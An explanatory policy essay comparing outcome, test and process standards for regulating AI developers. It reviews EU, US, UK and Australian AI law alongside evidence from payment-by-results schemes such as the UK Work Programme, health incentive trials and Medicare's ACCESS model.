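# Outcome standards and process standards for AI developers

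## Outcome, test and process standards, and which of them AI law uses

A government that wants driverless taxis to be safe can limit injuries per million miles and let the company decide how to stay under the limit. This is an outcome standard, a rule under which duties, payments or penalties depend on effects in the world. The government can also require the company to write a safety plan, test its cars before they carry passengers and report its crashes. These requirements are process standards, which a company meets by taking the required steps, whatever the result. Legislators now face this choice with the companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI).

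If a company does everything the process standard requires and its car then hits a pedestrian, it has still complied with that standard. But the crash counts toward the limit on injuries, and enough such crashes put the company in breach of that limit. A company that never wrote a plan but hurt nobody has broken only the process standard.

A test standard requires a given score on a specified test, for example that a model refuse 99% of a fixed list of requests for help with making weapons. Like an outcome standard, it concerns what the product does rather than how the company made it, and many legal writers call both "performance standards". But the score only measures how the model behaves in the test, so a model can pass and still do harm when people use it in ways the testers didn't anticipate. An input requirement covers what goes into a system or a firm, such as the quality of the training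 data, the qualifications of the staff or the amount of computing power.

Model evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can or will do, cause some confusion here. A law that requires a developer to run evaluations is a process standard. It becomes a test standard only if it also sets the score. (In machine learning, "outcome supervision" is a training method in which developers reward a model for its final answer rather than for each step of its reasoning, and is a different matter.)

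Buyers can use outcome standards too. Under payment by results, a public body pays a provider partly or wholly according to specified outcomes. An employment ministry might pay a training firm only a fixed sum for each client who is still in a job after six months. The firm chooses its methods and bears the risk of failing. A hospital could buy AI on similar terms, paying the supplier of a scan-reading system for each tumour it finds that the radiologists missed, instead of an annual licence fee. It is difficult to account for the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the provider. Some of the ministry's clients would have found work anyway, and the ministry would prefer not to pay the firm for them.

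### The National Academies' grid

Regulators' own labels are a poor guide to what a rule requires, because "performance-based" can mean a numerical limit on emissions in one industry and a duty to run a safety-management programme in another. A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the federal government, tried to clear this up in a 2018 report on high-hazard industries. The report's chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* separates rules that require a means (an action, a technology or a document) from rules that require an end (something to achieve or avoid). It also separates narrow ("micro") rules, aimed at one contributor to a problem, from broad ("macro") rules, aimed at the problem itself.

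American car regulations include both narrow and broad standards. The safety rules consist of hundreds of narrow standards for lighting, braking, stability and so on, each dealing with one factor in crashes. The fuel-economy rule is broad because it sets an average that a carmaker must reach across its whole fleet, and the carmaker can meet it with lighter bodies, smaller engines or a different mix of sales.

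With AI examples in the cells, the grid looks like this:

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Keep a log of every decision a hiring system makes | Score at least 99% on a fixed test of refusing dangerous requests |
| Broad | Write, follow and update a plan for finding and reducing a model's risks | Stay below a set number of injuries per million miles, or pay for whatever harm the system causes |

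Management-based regulation requires a firm to write and follow a plan but lets the firm decide what the plan contains.

The bottom right cell contains rather varied rules, including the committee's examples of the general duty of American employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards and the liability of offshore operators for oil spills. Neither sets a target figure. The law professor Cary Coglianese, whose earlier work supplied the basis for the grid, and the computer scientist Colton Crum return to this point in *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), a chapter on AI. They observe that a binding principle nobody can measure operates much as liability does, in that somebody has to decide after the event whether the company fell short. With a limit on injuries per mile, by contrast, the company can count its injuries and know whether it is within the limit.

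Inspectors can easily check a narrow means, but it may have little to do with the harm that worried the legislature. A narrow end leaves the company free to find a cheaper method, but measuring the result can be expensive or unreliable. Regulators can use a broad means where outcomes are hard to measure, provided they employ people who can tell a good plan from a bad one. A broad end targets the harm directly, but the National Academies warn that firms may discount a penalty if they believe the accident will never happen, or if bankruptcy would cap what they pay.

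### What the AI laws require

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places heavy duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or act as safety components in medical devices. Article 9 requires the developer to run a risk-management system throughout the product's life. Article 10 sets quality criteria for training and testing data, which makes it an input requirement. Article 11 requires technical documentation, Article 17 a quality-management system and Article 72 a plan for monitoring the product after sale. A developer could do all of this conscientiously and still sell a system that rejects good applicants.

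Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to setting an outcome standard. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the developer must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act gives no figure, so the developer picks the level, and a regulator who disagrees has to argue that it was not appropriate. European standards bodies are still working on the technical standards that go with the Act. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer that follows those standards will get a presumption of conformity. (Chris Reed is a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, and Microsoft funded the research.) If the standards include pass marks, Article 15 will work as a test standard for some products, but still not as an outcome standard.

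The duties of deployers, the firms that use a system, follow the same pattern. A bank with a high-risk credit-scoring system must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check the data it feeds in and keep logs. Reed and colleagues read most of these as duties of care: the bank guarantees that the system is monitored, not that nobody is harmed. They treat one duty as absolute, but it also requires an action rather than a result: the bank must suspend the system when it has reason to think there is a risk.

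General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have their own chapter in the Act. Their developers must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' chart *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). Free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. For models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, Article 55 adds a duty to "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. This evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate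 systemic risks, deal with and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. Of these duties, only mitigation is aimed at a result, and the article doesn't specify how far the risks must be reduced. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers can show compliance by following a code of practice that the authorities have assessed as adequate, or by other adequate means.

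These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, but the Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. If an evaluation reveals a dangerous capability, the Commission can demand under Article 93 that the developer reduce the risk. This power is the closest the chapter comes to judging a model by what it does, but it applies case by case, and the chapter sets no limit that a developer could look up in advance.

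In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its biggest change was to delay the main duties for high-risk systems. Those for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The high-risk duties described above therefore mostly do not bind anyone yet. The Omnibus did not change Articles 9, 15, 53 and 55. It also gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of certain AI systems, chiefly those that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model and those inside very large online platforms. The Office can enter premises, copy records and order a company to explain its system.

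The Omnibus changed one minor requirement from something like an outcome standard to a process standard. Article 4 had required companies to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and the new text adds that they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. White & Case's client summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, concludes that a company now runs less risk if an employee turns out not to know enough.

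The Omnibus also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. This ban is harder to classify because it is about half a standard for outputs and half a duty of care. It covers any system intended for the purpose, and any system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and for which such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". In the second case, a single bad image does not put a developer in breach, because the regulator has to show both that users can get such images repeatedly and that the developer's precautions were not good enough. The recitals, the explanatory part of the law, tie "adequate" to the state of the art and to whether the measures demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

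American legislators have mostly required companies to write things down. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The largest of them, those with revenue above $500 million a year, must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law does contain numbers for harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But those numbers only mark out what the framework has to deal with. The company sets its own thresholds, and it breaks the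 law by departing from its framework or misleading the public about it. This is management-based regulation with disclosure added. (On the National Academies' scheme, disclosure meant to inform the public is a narrow means, while disclosure meant to make a firm face its own risks is a broad one. SB 53 seems to aim at both.)

New York's RAISE Act nearly included a broad, though vague, outcome standard. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition of amendments that removed this ban and brought the bill close to California's law. As enacted, the Act requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework from 1 January 2027 and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates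 an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for some weeks. On its face the framework is a process standard, because it adds a step before release. It is hard to tell from outside whether officials also apply a pass mark, since the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in November 2026, according to The Information's *Trump Administration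 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Regimes that demand outcomes

Some older laws that also apply to AI are stricter, at least on paper. Reed and colleagues classify two of them as outcome-based: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, and the rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in the UK. Both require a firm to achieve specified outcomes, and in theory it doesn't matter why a firm fails. Reed and colleagues contrast these with the EU's and the UK's laws on online platforms, which require care and skill in finding and reducing the risks of harmful content.

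If the reason for failure is irrelevant, "the AI did it" is no defence, and data protection authorities have taken that view. Reed's team cite the Dutch tax authority, whose automated scoring system flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch regulator rejected this argument because a body that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for that output. European regulators likewise held the facial-recognition company Clearview AI responsible for its software's collection of more than three billion facial images, and did not accept that the collecting was the algorithm's own act. The FCA has been less definite. It suggested in earlier papers that it would not accept an AI's autonomy as an excuse, but its Mills Review of 2026 left the question to future reform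 of liability law.

Neither the FCA's Principles nor the GDPR's set a limit on harms, as a standard of injuries per million miles would. One of the FCA's Principles requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, but another requires due skill, care and diligence, which is a duty of care. The GDPR's principles mostly concern how a firm handles data, for instance by requiring it to collect no more than it needs, rather than what then happens to the people concerned. In the National Academies' grid, both sets of principles fall mostly among the broad duties, alongside the employer's duty to keep a workplace free of hazards. They also tend to apply to the bank or public body that uses an AI system more than to the company that trained the model, although Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023.

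Even these duties weaken in use, as Reed and colleagues describe. A regulator publishes guidance on how to comply, and its enforcement policy then states or implies that a firm that followed the guidance will only have to put things right for the future. The guidance mostly tells firms to set up governance systems to identify risks, add safeguards, monitor and improve. No such system can prevent every failure, so the regulator finds it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated one. The UK's data protection regulator, for example, reserves its stronger powers mainly for problems that grow in frequency or severity, and gives credit to firms that report themselves. Reed and colleagues call the remaining duty "due diligence", which is rather higher than reasonable care and skill but well short of an absolute duty.

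Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that regulators of the most advanced models begin with high-level principles, such as that systems should be safe and secure. Regulators would oversee developers closely and move towards specific rules as knowledge grows. Their reasons are sensible, since specific rules date quickly and regulators do not yet know which safety practices work. But if Reed's team are right about finance and data protection, some years of guidance may well turn a principle that demands safety into one that demands a decent safety process.

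### The case for each

Supporters of outcome standards usually argue first that they are flexible. A company judged on results can use whatever method works best and change it when a better one appears. Outcome standards are also neutral between technologies. Reed and colleagues note that when the law demands an outcome, the test is the same for a decision by an AI as for one by a person, and that human performance can itself be the standard, as it is in Britain's law on self-driving vehicles. Most importantly, outcome standards focus on the harm. Under a process standard, an inspector can confirm that a developer ran its tests and filed its documents without learning whether anyone is safer. Whether the required steps make people safer depends on whether the legislature guessed the right ones, and its guess can become outdated. Reed and colleagues point out that AI-made deepfakes did not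 fit neatly into the AI Act's high-risk categories.

The argument for process standards starts from the variety of harms that AI can cause. To limit a harm, a regulator has to identify it and find a way to measure it. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a restaurant that uses a general-purpose model to take orders. A regulator could easily write a standard for accurate orders, but it wouldn't cover the risk that arises when customers ask the model about life-threatening allergies. The developer may not know that the restaurant exists. Partly for this reason, Coglianese and Crum favour management-based regulation for such models. Rare disasters raise a separate problem, because years without one may not show that the risk is low. The National Academies also note that penalties after the event may be unacceptable as the only means of control when the harm could be catastrophic.

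## What evaluations of payment by results have found

Governments have tested the argument from flexibility for years by paying contractors, doctors and teachers for results. The evidence is mostly about payments rather than penalties, and about people rather than software. But the officials who wrote these contracts had to choose an outcome, measure it and work out how much of it the provider had caused, and an AI regulator would have to do the same.

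### The Work Programme

The largest British scheme was the Work Programme, which ran from 2011 to 2017. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) referred about two million unemployed people to contractors, who had up to two years to get each person into lasting work. DWP left the methods almost entirely to the contractors, an approach known as "black box" contracting. *The Work Programme* (Kay and Marlow, 2020), an impact assessment for DWP, puts the total cost at around £2.9 billion.

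A contractor could earn three kinds of payment for each person. Until 2014 it received a small fee when the person joined. It received the main payment once the person had been in work for three or six months, depending on their payment group, and then a further payment for every four weeks they stayed in work. For the largest group, people aged 25 and over who had claimed unemployment benefit for a year, the main payment came after six months and up to 12 smaller payments could follow. The joining fees made up 20% of spending over the programme's life. After they ended, DWP paid only for results.

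DWP divided the country into 18 areas, with two or three main contractors in each, and assigned people to them at random. This gave the contractors in an area similar caseloads, so DWP could compare them fairly, and it sent more people to whichever did better. It also set a minimum level of performance, 10% above its estimate of how many people would find work without help. By that estimate, a contractor that just met the minimum was placing 11 people for every 10 who would have found jobs anyway, and it could claim payment for all 11.

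Contractors reached only 87% of the minimum in the second year, even on a revised timetable that allowed for jobs arriving more slowly than DWP had first expected. They reached 141% in the fourth year and 119% over the programme as a whole. Kay and Marlow caution that these figures measure how contractors did against a commercial target, not whether the programme worked. Unemployment was also higher when the programme began than in its later years, so contractors would probably have improved against DWP's forecast whatever they did. DWP also estimated how many of the jobs contractors claimed were invalid and reduced payments accordingly, which had saved it £21 million by mid-2014, according to audit figures in the Centre for Public Impact's *The UK's Work Programme for the unemployed*.

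A single price per job would have tempted contractors to concentrate on people who were nearly ready to work (creaming) and neglect those who were not (parking). DWP's main defence was to sort people into nine payment groups (it later counted ten), mostly by the type of benefit they were claiming, and pay more for the groups it thought harder to place. Chris Grayling, then employment minister, told a parliamentary committee that the system had to be simple to administer and that people within each group would inevitably vary.

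That variation undermined the defence, because DWP paid contractors the same for every job within a group, although some people were much more likely to find one. *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes* (Carter and Whitworth, 2015) used a national household survey to identify 933 people who would have fallen into four of the groups, which covered about 90% of referrals. It concluded that the groups seemed more likely to build creaming and parking into the scheme than to prevent them, and that DWP could have set better prices by statistically predicting each person's chances of finding work. The survey data measure the incentive to cream and park, not how contractors responded to it.

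Interviews fill some of that gap. The evaluation DWP commissioned, which Carter and Whitworth quote, found that contractors "are engaging in creaming and parking, despite the differential payments regime". Several contractors ignored DWP's groups and sorted people with their own profiling systems. One subcontractor told researchers that staff saw "green" clients once or twice a week and "amber" ones at least once a fortnight, while a "red" client might get a phone call once a month. The subcontractor said colleagues avoided the word "parking" because it was politically incorrect, "but it's happening". DWP also relied on minimum standards of service that each contractor had promised, but some were too vague to enforce, and many participants didn't know about them.

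### Gamed, but apparently useful

For years DWP had no good estimate of what the programme achieved, because the programme had launched everywhere at once, leaving nobody to compare participants with. Its closure provided a comparison. Kay and Marlow matched people who reached 12 months of unemployment between January and March 2017, when DWP was still making referrals, with similar people who reached it between April and June, after referrals had stopped. Only 38% of the first group joined the programme, because job-centre staff made referrals by hand and often made none. Staff may have been selective about whom they referred, so Kay and Marlow compared the whole groups, including people who never joined.

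Over two years, the eligible group spent on average 17 more days in work and 26 fewer days on benefits. If all of the difference came from the 38% who joined, each participant spent about 46 more days in work and 70 fewer on benefits. Changes in the labour market between the two periods could account for up to 16 of the 46 days. Each £1 spent on the programme returned an estimated £1.50 to the public finances within two years, with a range of £1.00 to £2.01. The higher figure of £3.21 assumes that the gains continued for another two years.

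So contractors gamed the programme, but it probably still did some good, at least for this group. Both can be true because the impact assessment reports an average. A contractor can raise average employment by working hard with its green clients while only telephoning its red ones once a month. But the people with the greatest needs then get little help, and the government pays for jobs that many of the green clients would have found anyway. Kay and Marlow note earlier evidence that the programme worked less well for older people and people with health problems, many of whom were outside the group they studied.

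Gaming a standard for AI could do more harm than gaming did in employment programmes, where parked jobseekers were mostly left where they started. If a regulator limited the number of injuries linked to a model, the developer could meet the limit by preventing many minor injuries while neglecting a few ways the model could kill someone. The number of injuries would fall even if the public were in more danger.

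The impact assessment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from paying by results, because it compares the programme with ordinary job-centre support rather than with the same contractors doing the same work for a fixed fee. As a rough benchmark, Kay and Marlow summarise the results of other British schemes. Short work placements with employers produced 47 extra days in work over two years, and a scheme that combined work-based training with a guaranteed interview produced 50. Neither reduced time on benefits by nearly as much as the Work Programme, but the schemes served different people, so little can be concluded from the difference. The Work Programme estimate also covers only the programme's final months, when contractors were either at their most experienced or already winding down.

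### What reviews have been able to conclude

The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, had warned about this gap in the evidence in *Outcome-based payment schemes* (2015). The report covered the Work Programme, the Troubled Families programme, pilots to reduce reoffending at Peterborough and Doncaster prisons, and 19 overseas aid projects worth about £2.2 billion. It found too little evidence to judge either the individual schemes or payment by results as a method. Most schemes were still running, and only a few, such as Peterborough and a programme for girls' education, had set up a way to estimate what would have happened without the scheme. No central department was monitoring how well such contracts worked.

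According to the National Audit Office, payment by results is most likely to succeed where officials can measure the results and attribute them to the provider. Officials also need good data on past performance and a realistic idea of the provider's costs, so that they can set a price that attracts bids without overpaying. The office found that the government had often underestimated the costs and risks of these contracts, and had launched some without making proper use of pilots. Outcome standards therefore still take effort to administer, because officials who no longer inspect methods have to measure results instead.

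Research on outsourced employment services in other countries is similarly patchy. According to Carter and Whitworth, it suggests that contractors are no better than public agencies at getting people into jobs, although the contractors' clients tend to be more satisfied.

Health researchers have run more controlled studies, and their results are also mixed. A 2021 Cochrane review by Diaconu and colleagues covered 59 studies of paying for performance in low- and middle-income countries. Effects varied, and the review rated much of the evidence as low-certainty. Many of these schemes pay for services delivered, such as vaccinations or clinic visits, rather than for better health.

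An Afghan trial shows that the effect of payment by results depends heavily on what the paid person can control. Health workers in some areas received quarterly performance payments for about two years. According to the review *How can human resources for health interventions contribute to sexual, reproductive, maternal...*, the payments did not significantly raise the share of women who used contraception, came for check-ups or gave birth with skilled help. But staff in the paid areas took histories and examined patients more thoroughly, counselled them better and spent more time with them. The workers could decide how to treat patients but had much less influence over whether patients came.

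Three studies in Indian slums tested payment for a health outcome. Day-care workers received a bonus for each malnourished child whose weight improved. In the first study, a bonus of 100 rupees (about $1.40) reduced malnutrition from 43.0% to 38.8% in three months when mothers also received a free recipe book, but the bonus and the book each had almost no effect alone. A later study found no significant effect from 100 rupees and a reduction of about 5% from 200. *Performance-based incentives and community health workers' outputs, a systematic review* found only these three studies that measured health outcomes. Three months is a short time, but the results suggest that a small reward for an outcome can easily be wasted if the worker lacks the means to achieve it.

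### Trials that compare the two kinds of standard

Almost all of these studies compare payment by results with no such payment. A regulator choosing between an outcome standard and a process standard would want to see both tried on similar providers. *Different Strokes for Different Folks* (Mohanan, Donato and colleagues, 2021) reports such a trial in maternity care in the Indian state of Karnataka.

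*Different strokes for different folks* describes a study in which researchers offered some healthcare providers a contract that paid for "outputs", meaning their patients' health, and others a contract that paid for "inputs", meaning adherence to recommended medical treatment. The input contract is therefore closer to a process standard than to an input requirement. In economic theory, paying for health has the advantage of rewarding providers who find a better or cheaper method, while paying for treatment exposes them to less risk, since a patient may bleed even if the doctor does everything right.

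Contracts that paid for outcomes and contracts that paid for the recommended steps reduced heavy bleeding after birth, the largest cause of maternal deaths, by similar amounts. Providers could influence bleeding more than any other aspect of maternity care, so the trial tested outcome payments under rather favourable conditions.

How well each contract worked may have depended on the provider's qualifications. Providers with advanced qualifications did no better than the rest under the input contract. In their working paper, Mohanan and colleagues reported that these providers performed better under the output contract and used new strategies. In the published article, they conclude only that such providers "may have performed better".

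The two kinds of contract did about equally well, but that result may not carry over to AI. The input contract could work because medicine already knew which treatments prevent bleeding. Schuett and colleagues argued that regulators do not yet know which safety practices work for advanced AI, and a developer that faithfully follows an unproven checklist may prevent no harm. The tentative finding on skill is also relevant, because the leading AI developers employ highly qualified people who might find methods that no regulator would have thought to require. Both considerations favour outcome standards, provided the regulator can find an outcome as frequent and measurable as bleeding after birth.

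*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a randomised trial in government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, also in India. Teachers in some schools could earn bonuses for improving their pupils' test scores, while other schools received extra resources of similar value. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in schools that received neither. They also did significantly better than pupils in the schools with extra resources, and the researchers found no sign that the bonuses had done harm.

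This result favors paying by results more clearly than the Karnataka study does, but the alternative was weaker. The schools given extra resources had no particular reason to use them well, whereas the Karnataka input contract paid doctors for specific actions known to help. Requiring an AI company to devote a given share of its computing power to safety research would resemble the school grants. If a proven safety test existed, requiring the company to run it and fix any problems found would be closer to the Karnataka input contract.

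### Medicare's ACCESS model

The newest large scheme covers some AI products. On 5 July 2026, Medicare, the American public health insurance for older and disabled people, began paying for technology-supported care of chronic conditions under its ten-year ACCESS model. Software may deliver treatment itself under a clinician's supervision, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' (CMS) *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* gives the example of AI-guided exercise for people with joint or muscle pain. Participants include app developers and makers of wearable devices, according to *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* (Payerchin, 2026).

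Organisations receive a fixed annual amount for each patient and decide how to treat that patient. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the first-year maximum at $420 for patients with conditions such as diabetes or kidney disease, $360 for those at an earlier stage, and $180 for chronic pain or for depression and anxiety. Medicare pays its share of the first half in monthly instalments and withholds the rest until the patient's 12 months are over.

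The targets depend on where the patient started. Someone who joins with a systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) of 160 must lower it by 15 points or to below 130, so 145 is enough. Weight, cholesterol and blood sugar have similar targets, while patients with pain or depression report their own symptoms on standard questionnaires. A patient counts as a success only if the organisation reports every required measure on time and the patient meets every target. Patients who drop out or lose touch generally count as failures, so an organisation can't easily improve its figures by losing patients who are doing badly.

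An organisation earns the full amount if at least half of its patients succeed. Below that, its pay falls in proportion, so an organisation with a 40% success rate earns 40/50, or 80%, of the full amount. The reduction is capped at 50%, so an organisation with no successes would still get half the money, although CMS can expel poor performers. CMS also reduces pay if too many patients get a duplicate service elsewhere for the same condition, but it applies only the larger of the two reductions.

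This design is more cautious than the Work Programme's, which in its later years paid nothing for a client who stayed out of work. It also keeps many process standards, evidently because CMS does not trust the outcome payment alone to keep patients safe. Each organisation must appoint a doctor as medical director, use licensed staff, follow privacy and medical-device rules, and send updates to the patient's usual doctor.

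Some of the Work Programme's problems could recur in ACCESS. Payments are flat within each track and do not adjust for how ill a patient is, a concern that McDermott+'s *Assessing ACCESS* raises. CMS argues that basing targets on each patient's starting point reduces the incentive to avoid the sickest. This helps with a patient who has very high blood pressure, but less with one who has several conditions, because the organisation must meet a target for each condition before the patient counts. An organisation that can influence which patients it recruits would do better with those who have one manageable problem.

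The formula also doesn't account for how patients would have done without treatment. Blood pressure fluctuates, and people often sign up for treatment after an unusually high reading, so some would improve without any help. CMS will credit the organisation with that improvement. Organisations can submit final readings up to 90 days early for the heart and metabolic conditions, and up to 180 days early for pain and mental health. A later relapse does not cancel the success, though CMS collects the later readings for auditing.

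The government will judge the model as a whole by a different test. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* says the agency can consider making the model permanent if it improves quality without raising costs, or cuts costs without harming quality. Using two tests is sensible because a payment rule has to be simple enough for hundreds of organisations to follow, and a separate study can then be used to measure whether patients are healthier than they would have been without the model.

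Payerchin reported that by September 2026 CMS had accepted 160 organisations, and private insurers covering 165 million Americans had pledged to adopt similar payment methods. Four more tracks, for heart failure, chronic lung disease, substance use and quitting tobacco, will open in spring 2027, according to Vaidya (2026) in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*. NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026) told pharmacists that in late November Medicare patients were receiving letters about the scheme. The first patients will not complete their 12 months until July 2027, so ACCESS so far provides evidence only about how to design such a contract, not whether it works.

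### How AI developers compare

Like the providers who did well, AI developers have skilled staff and can change their products quickly. The largest can also afford to wait for payment or absorb a penalty, which small employment charities often could not. Companies that sell AI for one defined job have much more in common with the successful providers. The supplier of a blood-pressure app or a scan-reading system has identifiable patients, a baseline measurement and a result within months, so its customers could copy much of the ACCESS contract.

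The developer of a general-purpose model has much less information for measuring outcomes. The Work Programme's contractors had a list of clients, and the government could check each client's employment in tax records. A model developer may have no such list, and no public register records the harms that follow from the use of its model. DWP could also estimate how many people would have found work anyway, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many frauds or suicides would have occurred without chatbots.

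The schemes also tolerated a lot of failure. An ACCESS organisation can miss its targets for half of its patients and still collect the full fee, which is reasonable when the patients were already ill and may not improve. A regulator could allow the same failure rate for an AI tutor meant to raise pupils' marks, but not for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because the harm from one failure might outweigh the benefit of every success.

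## Choosing the outcome and the level to compare it with

Before a regulator can count anything, it has to choose the effect that matters and a level to compare it with. For ACCESS, CMS chose measures such as blood pressure and compared each patient with their own starting point. The right choices are often less obvious for AI.

For a driverless taxi, the effect could be deaths, injuries, all collisions or only the collisions that the taxi caused. The choice can change how safe the same car appears. A taxi that brakes hard at every shadow it can't identify may hit fewer pedestrians but be hit from behind more often, so it would do well on serious injuries and badly on collisions. A total also doesn't show who gets hurt. Injuries could fall overall because passengers are safer, even though cyclists are in more danger.

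The comparison level, or baseline, matters just as much. Suppose a company's taxis injure three people per million miles. With invented figures for everyone else, the company passes or fails depending on the baseline:

| Baseline | Injuries per million miles | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Zero harm | 0 | Fails |
| The company's own record last year | 5 | Passes |
| Average human driver | 4 | Passes |
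| Careful human driver | 2 | Fails |
| Best rival system | 1 | Fails |

No driver or machine could meet a zero-harm standard for long, so for taxis it amounts to a ban. It makes more sense for tasks nobody needs an AI to do, such as producing child sexual abuse material. A company's own past performance is easy to look up, but using it as the baseline favours companies that started badly, because a company that is already very safe has little room to improve. Comparing with the best available system gives the whole industry a target, and pollution regulators often set limits this way. For taxis, though, it could keep a self-driving car off the road even if it is safer than the human drivers it would replace.

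### The Productivity Commission's argument

Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the federal government on economic policy, thinks regulators should ask whether the expected harm is greater with AI than without it. In October 2024 it opposed a government proposal for mandatory guardrails on AI in high-risk settings. In its submission, quoted in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo 2026), the Commission argued that if regulators measure risk against an imaginary perfect world, their rules will cover many uses that are not very risky. By the Commission's test, a self-driving system should be compared with a competent, licensed driver rather than a world without road deaths, and a diagnostic tool with a health practitioner who has no such tool.

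The Commission also wanted governments to regulate outcomes where possible, because rules about a particular technology quickly become outdated. It repeated this in an interim report in August 2025, where it called AI-specific regulation a last resort and asked the government to pause the guardrails while it looked for gaps in existing law. The Commission kept these recommendations in its final report in December 2025. By then the government largely agreed. Its national AI plan, published eight days earlier, relied on existing law, and according to Yoo, the web page for the guardrails proposal now states that the government will not proceed with it "at this time".

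The Commission is surely right that zero is the wrong baseline for a task that somebody has to do anyway. But its driving example uses a competent driver, which is a standard of conduct, rather than whoever would otherwise have been driving. Driverless taxis also replace trips by tired, distracted and drunk drivers, as well as some trips by bus. In the table above, the company passes when compared with the average driver but fails when compared with the careful one.

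The Commission warned that rules written in advance around typical uses and harms are likely to be ineffective, because the harms are still unknown. Outcome standards have the same problem, because a regulator cannot set a limit on a harm it has not thought of. For unforeseen harms, the Commission's approach mostly leaves general laws, such as those on negligence and consumer protection, which courts apply after somebody has been hurt.

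### Careful and competent drivers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses both kinds of comparison. It requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and making roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without the vehicles.

These aims can conflict. The taxi in the table would make the roads safer by replacing average drivers, but it is less safe than a careful driver and so should not be on the road. A fleet as safe as careful drivers could still increase injuries if people switched to it from trains, putting more cars on the road.

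The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, whose work led to the Act, had considered three levels: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer overall than the average driver. Everyone they consulted agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about the rest, so the Commissions recommended leaving the choice to ministers.

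The June 2026 draft statement in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets the minimum safety level at that of careful and competent drivers. The department argues that this is better than average, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted, or skilled but careless. The government's press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), made the same point. The department also found that nobody had defined a higher level that it could measure. A planned United Nations regulation uses a similar standard, and the department feared that demanding more would delay vehicles that could save lives.

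Nine of the draft's ten principles are about how vehicles drive or how companies design them. Vehicles should:

- obey traffic law and the Highway Code
- keep control at all times
- predict, detect and respond to hazards
- adapt to the road and the weather
- behave predictably
- interact safely with all road users, particularly the most vulnerable
- interact safely with the emergency services
- drive themselves only within the limits of their design
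- take account of the territory where they operate

The remaining principle is closer to an outcome: vehicles should improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

The principle about territory also restricts which baseline a company can use. If a company relies on a comparison with human drivers, the data must come from comparable places and circumstances, and must sufficiently represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. A company could not make its cars look good by comparing their record on quiet suburban streets with a national average that includes drunk drivers on country lanes.

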